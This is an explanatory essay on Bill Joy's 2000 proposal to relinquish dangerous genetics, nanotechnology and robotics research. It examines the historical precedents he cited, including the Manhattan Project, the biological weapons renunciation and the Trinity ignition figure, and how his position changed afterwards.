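# Bill Joy's 2000 proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies, and the precedents he cited for it

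## What happened in 2000, and what is relinquishment?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the American computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired. In it he proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He abbreviated the three fields as GNR and called giving up this work relinquishment.

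Joy knew that relinquishment would sound naive, so he cited historical precedents. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had come to regret parts of what they did. In 1946 governments discussed putting atomic energy under international control but failed to agree. The United States later abandoned biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy drew from these cases both his fear of what would happen if nobody acted and his hope that people could act in time.

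### Joy and the essay

Joy grew up in the suburbs of Detroit and studied engineering at the University of Michigan. In 1975 he went to Berkeley as a graduate student in computer science. He made his name there with Unix, an operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs) that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had developed at Bell Labs. In 1977, according to the Online Archive of California, he assembled and distributed the first tapes of the Berkeley Software Distribution, a package of additions to Unix. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), he recalled charging $50 a tape and named himself and Kirk McKusick as the main contributors among many. Later versions were complete operating systems with fast networking code, and they became some of the main software of the early internet.

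In 1982 Joy joined three other founders at Sun, where he turned to designing processors and later worked on the Java programming language. He also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. It was unusual for someone with this background to warn about technology, and he stressed in the essay that he was not a Luddite and had always believed good engineering improves people's lives.

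Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he and Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, both spoke at Telecosm, George Gilder's technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a panel Joy had missed. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate and that humans would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear a man he respected describe them as a near-term possibility.

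Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described people who let machines make more and more of their decisions until they could no longer safely switch the machines off. Its author, named only on the next page, was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. He then read Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to succeed human beings. He also flew to Los Angeles to ask his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, what he thought. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

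Joy had worried about nanotechnology earlier. At a conference in 1989 he said that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethical issues, but physicists he talked to afterwards persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that computing power would keep growing for another 30 years, and that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind.

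Eleven years later, Joy described the essay's origins with a different emphasis. He told the Computer History Museum's interviewer that people had written a great deal about the dangers of technology in the 1950s, but that discussion had since died down. While working on a global poverty project with the Aspen Institute, a forum for policy discussion, he found a way to tell that story again, and he took it to the editor of Wired, who helped him shape it. The two accounts are compatible, since the essay mentions that he had raised these issues at two Aspen events. The later account helps explain why the essay is a personal narrative for a general magazine and moves quickly through its history. Joy gives the American decision on biological weapons two short paragraphs, and names neither the president who made it nor the year.

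The essay ran in the April 2000 issue, which was out by 17 March, when The Register published *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*. The reporter called the essay a landmark, noted that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, and doubted that Joy's ideas about enforcement were practical. In July Sid Karin (2000), who directed a partnership of American supercomputing centres, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. At the end of 2003, soon after Joy left Sun, Wired interviewed him in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, where the interviewer described the essay as "a striking display of ambivalence from a premier technologist".

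Joy moved on to investing in green energy. In the 2011 interview he said that the dangers he had described still threatened us, but that he was not very good at policy work and found it depressing.

### The premise

Joy's proposal rests on a claim about how GNR technologies differ from the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities, so these weapons stayed mostly in the hands of governments. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to use GNR technologies, without rare materials or large facilities. He also expected their products to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a robot able to build more robots could multiply after its maker had lost control of it. Together, these properties would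 allow an individual or a small group, by design or by accident, to do damage that had once required a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies seeking profit, rather than military laboratories, were doing most of the work of developing these technologies, which he saw as another reason the work would be hard to stop.

### Relinquishment and three related terms

Joy defines *relinquishment* as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". If a laboratory could work out how to make a molecular machine that builds copies of itself from ordinary matter, but its scientists and everyone else in the field decided not to find out, they would have relinquished that technology. A moratorium, by contrast, is an agreed temporary halt. Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out alternatives, including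 leaving Earth and building defences against each technology, such as an artificial immune system that would hunt down runaway nanomachines. He judged that such defences would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the thing they guarded against.

Joy does not always use "relinquishment" as he defines it. He also applies the word to the 1946 idea that nations should hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency, to the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, and to the abolition of nuclear weapons, which he hoped to see. In these cases governments would give up or hand over a kind of weapon or a programme. Under his definition, people would go further and leave certain things undiscovered.

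A state's declared decision to give up a class of weapon is narrower than relinquishment and is better called *renunciation*. The standard example is President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would no longer make or use biological weapons, though research on vaccines and other defences continued. A renunciation can be unilateral, as this one was, and it need not close any field of science.

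*Verification* is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For example, a government might declare which of its factories handle certain chemicals, then let foreign inspectors compare the declaration with the plants. Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. His rule of thumb was that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work.

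That rule raises the problem of *dual use*, a term for knowledge, materials or equipment that serve both peaceful and hostile ends. A fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspecting the tank alone reveals little about the owner's intentions. Joy does not use the term, but he describes the problem. He thought the atomic scientists faced a simpler situation in 1945 because nuclear technology divided fairly well into commercial and military uses, and outsiders could detect tests and measure radioactivity. He wrote that GNR technologies do not divide clearly in that way.

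Two treaties come up throughout the argument. One, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It separates lawful from unlawful work by purpose and quantity, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so a vaccine maker may keep a culture that a weapons maker may not.

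The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they hold. Unlike the BWC, it has a permanent inspectorate to check compliance.

### The precedents in order

Joy scatters his historical cases through the essay and omits some dates. The table lists them in chronological order, with the lesson he drew from each.

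| Year | What happened | What Joy drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August. | A project can run on under its own momentum after the original reason for it has gone, so scientists must think about consequences beforehand. |
| 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal report and then the Baruch Plan propose international control of atomic energy. The United Nations never adopts the plan. | There was a chance to avoid the nuclear arms race, and it disappeared very quickly. |
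| 1969 | The United States renounces biological weapons. | A country can be safer without a weapon that is costly to invent and easy for others to copy. |
| 1972 | States begin to sign the BWC. | Nations can put relinquishment into a treaty, and work on verifying this one offers a starting point for GNR technologies. |
| 1993 | States begin to sign the CWC. | With the BWC, it could be the start of a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. |
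| 1995 | Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the wartime bomb project, calls on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. | Individual scientists carry responsibility too, and a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath would answer Bethe's call. |
| 2000 | Joy publishes his essay. | Serious discussion of GNR technologies is starting late, but the chance to assert control has not yet gone. |

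The timeline of nuclear weapons helps explain Joy's urgency. The United States presented the Baruch Plan less than a year after the first atomic test, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Joy complained that the Pugwash Conferences, the arms control meetings scientists have held since 1957, began about 15 years too late. He wanted the discussion of GNR technologies to start before the first disaster.

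For Joy, the atomic story is a warning because able and well-meaning people built something terrible, were shocked by the result, and then failed to contain it. His reason for hope is the biological weapons story, and he calls the American decision "a shining example of relinquishment".

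## What exactly did Bill Joy ask for?

Most of Joy's essay is about danger, and his remedy takes up only a few pages near the end. There he asks for several separate things, some from governments and others from companies or individual scientists, without saying which matter most or how they depend on one another.

### The requests

Joy's central request was the limit on "certain kinds of knowledge". He knew that this went against a long tradition, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that all men by nature desire to know. He argued that if open access to knowledge and its unlimited development now put everyone in clear danger of extinction, common sense demands that people reexamine even their oldest beliefs about its value. He did not claim to know yet which knowledge people should give up. He wrote that they would first have to agree on what they wanted and where they were heading, and only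 then might they "understand what we can and should relinquish".

Joy proposed this limit only after rejecting technological shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested an immune system against runaway nanomachines, but Joy feared it might attack the biosphere itself. He also quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who expected research on a complete missile defence to produce weapons worse than missiles.

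Next, he asked for a way to check that people were keeping to the limits. Enforcing relinquishment, he wrote, would take a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", because companies were pursuing GNR technologies throughout the economy. (The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to use as a model.) Inspectors would have to check cyberspace as well as physical facilities. Joy does not explain what inspecting cyberspace would involve, but the need for it follows from his premise that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. He expanded on this in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, a 2000 interview with Casey Walker, saying that biologists dreamed of doing their genetic engineering on computers, and that as a field becomes more computational, the barrier to entry gets very low and finally disappears. Inspectors who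 visited only laboratories would therefore miss much of the dangerous work.

Companies would resist this because their value often lies in what they keep secret. A biotechnology firm that let inspectors study its methods would risk revealing those methods to a rival. Joy called this the critical issue and suggested that governments could make openness acceptable by "providing new forms of protection for intellectual property", but did not say what that protection would be.

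Joy also wrote that verifying compliance would require scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. Presumably colleagues would notice things that inspectors could not. He did not propose a legal duty to report violations or any protection for whistleblowers. He repeated the call for an oath later in 2000 at a conference in Camden, Maine, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*.

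Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help people "build toward a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". In parentheses he added a smaller goal of getting rid of all but 100 nuclear weapons worldwide. Citing an article by Paul Doty in the journal Nature, he reckoned that 100 weapons would have roughly the destructive power that all sides used in the Second World War. This would be considerably easier than abolition and would remove the threat of extinction. But states that kept the last 100 weapons would not have given up nuclear weapons, so the smaller goal would make people safer without doing much to build the habit of relinquishment. Joy admitted that abolition would be politically hard, since the US Senate had recently rejected a treaty that would have banned nuclear tests.

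Joy's last request was for discussion, and it was the only one he had already begun to act on. He had spoken at the Aspen Institute and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the dangers of GNR technologies as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences. His "immediate hope" was for a much larger discussion among people from many backgrounds.

The request for discussion was also the oldest part of the proposal. In October 1999 Joy gave a short talk at the Academy's induction ceremony for new members, which the Academy published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He described many of the same dangers and said that science was "providing possibilities but no useful limits". His only request was that organisations like the Academy bring together a diverse group of people to discuss the future. The Wired essay expanded this talk and added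 relinquishment, verification and the oath.

### What he left out

Joy describes outcomes he fears, such as an engineered plague, runaway nanomachines that consume the biosphere, and robots that build evolved copies of themselves. He does not name a field, experiment or organism that people should leave alone. Many lines of research might lead to each outcome, and he does not say at which step a laboratory should stop.

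Joy does not say who would decide whether a technology is too dangerous. He mentions the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Pugwash Conferences as places to discuss the issue, but he does not give either of them, or any government or international agency, the power to decide. He sets no penalty for companies that refuse inspections or scientists who break the oath, and he does not discuss what to do about countries that refuse to take part.

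Joy set no timetable either, although he thought the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching". He expected a breakthrough within 20 years to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He also warned that the final step to a self-replicating technology might be small and sudden, unlike the final step to the atomic bomb. If so, it would be unsafe to wait for a clear sign that it was time to stop, and setting a date or threshold in advance would matter more.

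Joy mentioned legal enforcement only in a footnote. He cited David Forrest's paper on regulating nanotechnology, which considered strict liability, under which whoever causes damage must pay for it even if they are not at fault. Forrest argued that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology under such a rule. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought", and he did not say what the regulation should contain.

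Some of the essay's vagueness was deliberate. In the 2003 interview with Wired, Joy said that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed a set of solutions. He added that he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon afterwards and wished it had received more attention. But he also described two attempts at a book. The first was a wake-up call, which he no longer thought people needed. The second was prescriptive, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. So more than three years after the essay, he still lacked a plan he was willing to defend at length, and the vagueness was not only a stylistic choice. He had already told Walker in 2000 that society lacked the institutions to make such choices and would have to develop new ones.

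Joy wrote in the essay that he would continue his own work on making software more reliable, because he believed that more reliable software made the world safer. He added that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could imagine that day coming. Elsewhere in the essay he was less comfortable, and wondered whether he was building tools that would help others construct a replacement for the human species.

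Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, pressed Joy on this at a public forum in San Francisco's Grace Cathedral in February 2001. Richard Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reported her challenge for the San Jose Mercury News: "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory." Her point was that progress in robotics depended on very fast computers, which Joy had helped make. In his essay, Joy bases his forecast of intelligent machines on growth in computing power, but he never says whether relinquishment would cover the computers as well as the robots.

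### Whole fields or particular knowledge

Because Joy did not say exactly where to draw the line, many readers thought he wanted to close whole fields of research. One was Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in the hotel bar had first alarmed Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) defined relinquishment as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research" and gave nanotechnology as his example. *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), which circulated on an internet mailing list, interpreted him as wanting bans on research and international controls on science. It argued that such bans would fail, and that even a plausible attempt at them would require a global police state.

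Parts of Joy's essay support these readers' interpretation. He wrote that the power of destructive self-replication, more than anything else, should give people pause. He also called self-replication the "modus operandi of genetic engineering", since genetic engineers use the machinery of the cell to copy their designs. A rule against making things that copy themselves would therefore cover nearly everything genetic engineers do. Similarly, he thought it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a species of robots, so anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding the species would have to avoid the intelligent robot too. Towards the end he went further and questioned the culture of perpetual economic growth.

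Joy sometimes went further in interviews and talks than in the essay. When Walker asked whether he could see a political movement that could constrain the entire sector of technological development, Joy answered, "That would be very rational." At Grace Cathedral, according to Scheinin, he suggested that scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if new gene therapies might save a child from incurable cancer. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked him whether people really wanted to give up their understanding of the human genome because of a speculative theory.

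However, the wording of the proposal is narrower. Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies", and he applied relinquishment to technologies that are "too dangerous". He also praised golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, although a ban on whole fields would have stopped that work. He believed everyone would agree it was probably a good thing, if its developers took proper care over the dangers of moving genes between species. He said his main concern about genetic engineering was that it gave people the power to create a plague, by accident or on purpose. Even at Grace Cathedral his position was conditional. He spoke of a dire cost to society, and when the discussion returned to the sick child, he said he might forgo new treatments if finding them involved risky genetic research.

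Kurzweil's article also contains evidence for the narrow reading. He wrote that, after debating in public and in private, he and Joy agreed that technology would and should progress, and differed only on the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how narrowly to define what should be given up. Kurzweil thought only a fine-grained version was workable.

The narrow reading fits what Joy wrote better, but his own reasoning makes it hard to maintain. He recognised that GNR technologies are dual use, and the techniques for putting a vitamin gene into rice overlap with those for altering a virus. If scientists give up the techniques, they also give up the rice. They could instead keep the techniques and forbid only the making of plagues, as the Biological Weapons Convention does with its general purpose criterion, but that would restrict only the use of the knowledge, which would remain available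 to the individuals Joy was worried about. The narrow reading therefore requires some knowledge that is essential for making a plague but not for making the rice. Such knowledge may exist (how to make a particular virus more contagious, for example), but Joy did not identify any or explain how to recognise it.

### Voluntary restraint and enforcement

Joy was also unclear about whether relinquishment would be voluntary. In *Manifest Technology*, an October 2000 article for a New Jersey newspaper, Douglas Dixon described a call for public discussion and perhaps for "voluntary relinquishment". This reading fits the parts of the essay about the oath, personal responsibility and the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion. But Joy also wrote about "enforcing relinquishment", and a worldwide inspection system makes little sense if everyone is free to decline.

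Joy's account of the danger implies that relinquishment would need enforcement. If one person could release an engineered plague, an oath kept by nearly every scientist would still leave everyone exposed to the few who did not keep it. Since those few might need little more than a computer and some information, inspectors would have to look into a great many private lives to find them. Joy conceded that verification would inevitably raise tensions with individual privacy and with companies' wish to keep information to themselves, and he expected "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action". In return, he offered companies better protection for their intellectual property, but he offered private individuals nothing comparable.

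Within days, Peter Trei objected on a politics and technology mailing list run by the journalist Declan McCullagh, under the heading *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*. He called the essay "manna from heaven" for people who wanted to tighten control over others, and predicted that they would cite it to restrict privacy and anonymity.

Joy told John Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the New York Times as it went on sale, that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. This is a serious admission, since by his own account companies did most of the work on GNR technologies. He still thought that a technological species could survive, but only with additional care.

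By 2003 Joy had moved towards self-restraint by scientists. He told Wired that he was not asking the government to impose restraint, and that centralised strategies, such as the American surveillance programme Total Information Awareness, did not work. Instead, he said, "People in the various scientific communities have to police themselves." When the interviewer asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." He expected that after one serious accident the public would want to jail the researchers responsible. If he was right, scientists would start to police themselves only after the kind of disaster that relinquishment was supposed to prevent.

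He also said in that interview that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. He seems to have reasoned that if dangerous tools were everywhere, governments would respond with the kind of surveillance he disliked. That may be true, but the essay's proposal has a similar problem, because keeping the tools out of people's hands also requires extensive monitoring.

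### What he said and did afterwards

Joy's later proposals were more practical and gradually moved away from his 2000 definition of relinquishment. Scheinin reported that at Grace Cathedral in 2001, Joy again suggested the oath, along with making companies count the risk of catastrophe as a cost in their accounts and limiting free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. When critics called him an enemy of the open society for this last idea, he asked what people were getting from society if it could not be protected "from these kooks".

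Joy had signed a contract for the follow-up book and was writing it in a New York hotel room full of books about plague and nuclear explosions when terrorists attacked the city on 11 September 2001. He later said that thousands of people then began writing about the same dangers. He eventually abandoned the book.

Joy later gave more detail about how limits on knowledge might work. *Proceed With Caution* (2004), Jon Gertner's New York Times profile of him, reported that he put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" as high as 50 percent. Joy wanted businesses to insure against catastrophes if their peers judged their research risky, and he wanted science guilds, or professional bodies, to have the authority to restrict access to dangerous ideas. John Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* quoted the profile on how a guild might refuse a company genetic information, or the cost of insurance might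 bankrupt it. These proposals came closer to a mechanism than anything in the essay, because they included who would decide and what the consequences would be.

The following year he and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about relinquishment in 2000, wrote a joint article for the New York Times objecting to the publication of the genome of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their two main demands. They asked scientific organisations to make international agreements limiting such publications, and they called for "a new Manhattan Project to develop specific defenses" against biological threats, natural or human-made. The second demand is very different from Joy's position in 2000, when he thought defences against engineered organisms would take too long to arrive and be too dangerous to build.

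Joy also put money into defence. By early 2006 he had become a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture capital firm. In his TED talk that February, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he said the firm had just raised $200 million for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, a large sum given that its previous fund had been $400 million. The partners had identified ten gaps in the world's pandemic readiness, including a shortage of antiviral drugs, slow diagnosis and vaccines that took too long to make. They hoped to finance or speed up about ten projects that would reach the market within a couple of years. The firm had also set aside $100 million for environmental technology.

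Joy did not present the fund as a solution to the problems raised in his essay. He told the audience that technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology, and that better policy was necessary. The policy he described relied heavily on insurance. A company would no longer need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, but would have to persuade an actuary, who calculates risks for insurers, that the drug was safe. Joy told Gregory Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, an interview for New Scientist, that dangerous products would become expensive and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones.

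An insurance premium high enough to stop a company would bring about a kind of relinquishment without anyone having to list forbidden research. Forrest had predicted a similar effect from strict liability. In 2000 Joy took Forrest's argument to show that only government regulation was left, but by 2006 he was recommending insurance as a replacement for regulation. Insurance is a weak defence against the danger he stressed most, because someone who means to release a virus will not buy a policy.

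Whether Joy still wanted relinquishment by then depends on how the word is defined. In 2003 he told Wired that he stood by everything he had written. In the TED talk he did not use the word "relinquishment", and asked to "limit access to certain information" because people on the defensive side needed an advantage over those who would abuse the technology. He was therefore assuming that defenders would go on acquiring dangerous knowledge and would keep it from others, whereas under the essay's definition nobody would seek it. He was also much more hopeful about what people would have to give up, and told Huang that they could greatly reduce the risk "without losing much of our ability to innovate".

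In his 2000 essay, Joy argued that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely, and that "Once they are out, they are out." By 2006 he was complaining that anyone could download the gene sequences of pathogens from the internet. By his earlier argument, restricting access came too late for those sequences, though it might still help with any that scientists had yet to publish.

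## What did the atomic scientists regret, and what does it prove?

Joy's belief that people must act before a dangerous idea gets out owed much to his reading of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In Joy's telling, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, took on the work because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test, Trinity, was only weeks away, on 16 July. After the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later, Joy writes, the physicists at first felt fulfilled that the bomb had worked, then felt horror at the number of dead, and then became sure that nobody should drop another. In November 1945 Oppenheimer still argued that knowledge is good in itself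 and that scientists must accept the consequences, but he later said that the physicists had "known sin". Joy concluded that scientists must take personal responsibility before a process can "take on a life of its own".

This account treats several kinds of regret as one. Oppenheimer made the remark about sin in a lecture in November 1947 (Joy's date of 1948 is that of its publication), but in Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. He did regret that diplomacy came too late. When he was asked in 1965 about opening talks with the Soviet Union to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, he said that it was twenty years too late and should have been done the day after Trinity, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, regretted the way the United States used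 the bomb. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), he argued that the country should first have exploded one high above Tokyo as a warning, yet he had spent the years after the war pressing for a much larger weapon.

Joy's proposal needs a rarer kind of regret, the wish never to have done the work. Few of the atomic scientists expressed that.

### Why the work went on

Joy reports that shortly after Germany's surrender some physicists told Oppenheimer that perhaps the project should stop. Oppenheimer answered that the United Nations, which governments were about to found, ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy calls this reason "a bit strange". (Other accounts place a meeting with the same argument some months earlier, while Germany was still fighting.)

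Oppenheimer's argument for finishing the bomb seems less strange beside the ideas of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised Los Alamos from the end of 1943. Bohr hoped that the bomb would frighten nations into cooperating, which required them to know about it. If Los Alamos had stopped, others could still have used the physics, and governments would have designed the United Nations without knowing that one aircraft could destroy a city. Oppenheimer may have been wrong, and the argument suited his wish to finish the job, but he was thinking about consequences, which Joy accuses the physicists of failing to do.

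The government had never built the bomb only to deter Germany. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. So the original purpose disappeared only for the scientists who had joined out of fear of Hitler.

One of the scientists, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos. He had come with the British team in early 1944, hoping that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. In March he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, a remark The Independent also reports. He stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about him, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that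 they had abandoned their project long before. He left before Christmas, according to the nuclear science museum's extract from his memoir, *Rotblat Account*.

The authorities made it difficult for Rotblat to leave. They showed James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on the history of the scientists' disarmament movement, adds that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. According to Digital Commonwealth's description of an interview with him, the authorities also told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. In *Retrospective*, John Holdren, an American physicist and policy adviser, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure did not slow the work, and we can't infer from it how many others would have followed, since his colleagues never learned that he had left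 in protest.

Rotblat's *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) also gives the best evidence on Joy's question of why the others stayed. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and meant to debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Curiosity and ambition come close to what Joy means by momentum, but saving lives in the Pacific was a different kind of reason, and Joy accepts that it weighed heavily with President Truman.

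### The protests of 1945

Joy mentions in passing that some scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb instead of dropping it on cities. Most of them worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had finished most of its work by 1945 and had more time to think about what would follow.

A committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck, completed its report on 11 June 1945. The Franck Report warned that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long, and that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after it first revealed the weapon. It argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed instead a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the new United Nations. It also said that scientists had often found protection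 against the weapons they made possible, but could not promise any against this one. Joy made the same argument about genetics and nanotechnology 55 years later.

Franck took the report to Washington, where he could not see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and had to leave it with an aide. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note pointing out that it did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. Compton's political outlook differed markedly from that of the Franck group, according to an article in CERN Courier. On 16 June, Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the government that they could not propose a technical demonstration likely to end the war. The committee advising Stimson on the bomb had already recommended using it without warning, and it confirmed that advice on 21 June.

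Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist on Franck's committee, then petitioned President Truman. The petition was dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Its 70 signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Historians have found no sign that Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

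Neither document asked the laboratories to stop. In July Compton had a colleague poll 150 of the Chicago scientists on what to do with the bomb. Most favoured some form of demonstration, and nearly half of those polled wanted a military one in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. About 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, and only three people wanted to keep it secret and unused for the rest of the war. Freeman Dyson, a physicist whom Joy quotes, said that the bomb fell because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no. Several people had objected in writing to a surprise attack before the bomb was dropped, but they had no power over the decision.

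### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

Joy's most alarming claim about the physicists is that they went ahead with the Trinity test despite a calculated "three-in-a-million chance" of destroying the world. He cites no source for the figure, and its history suggests that no one calculated it.

Teller raised the underlying fear at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). He wondered whether an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who would lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did the first calculations. In a 1991 interview with the science writer John Horgan, Bethe said that he had found the reaction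 "just incredibly unlikely", and that his only worry at Trinity was that part of the bomb he had helped design might not work (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

The three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the paragraph. Buck wrote that Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it "slightly less". Joy presented Compton's limit as the physicists' estimate.

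Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, had cited the same figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975. Bethe replied that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe also thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Compton's 1956 memoir supports Bethe. In it, Compton recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody must ever make atomic bombs unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea. He gave no percentage for an acceptable risk.

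In 1946 Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, which a post on the forum LessWrong, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* (2026), explains step by step. For the reaction to spread, hot air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which interact with nuclei and radiate energy that does not heat the surrounding air. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, more than they expected. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The two came closest at billions of degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would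 also have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and by the post's estimate the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million.

The 1946 report gives no probability to compare with Joy's figure. It is also a little less certain than Bethe was in later life. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but leaves open a "distant possibility" of some less simple mode of burning and recommends more work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe played down the concern that remained in 1945. Wellerstein notes that Teller had the physicist Gregory Breit's group redo the calculation from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, with essentially the same result.

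After giving the figure, Joy says that Oppenheimer arranged for a possible evacuation of south-western New Mexico. The plans were actually for radioactive fallout. Evacuating part of one state would not have helped if the atmosphere had ignited.

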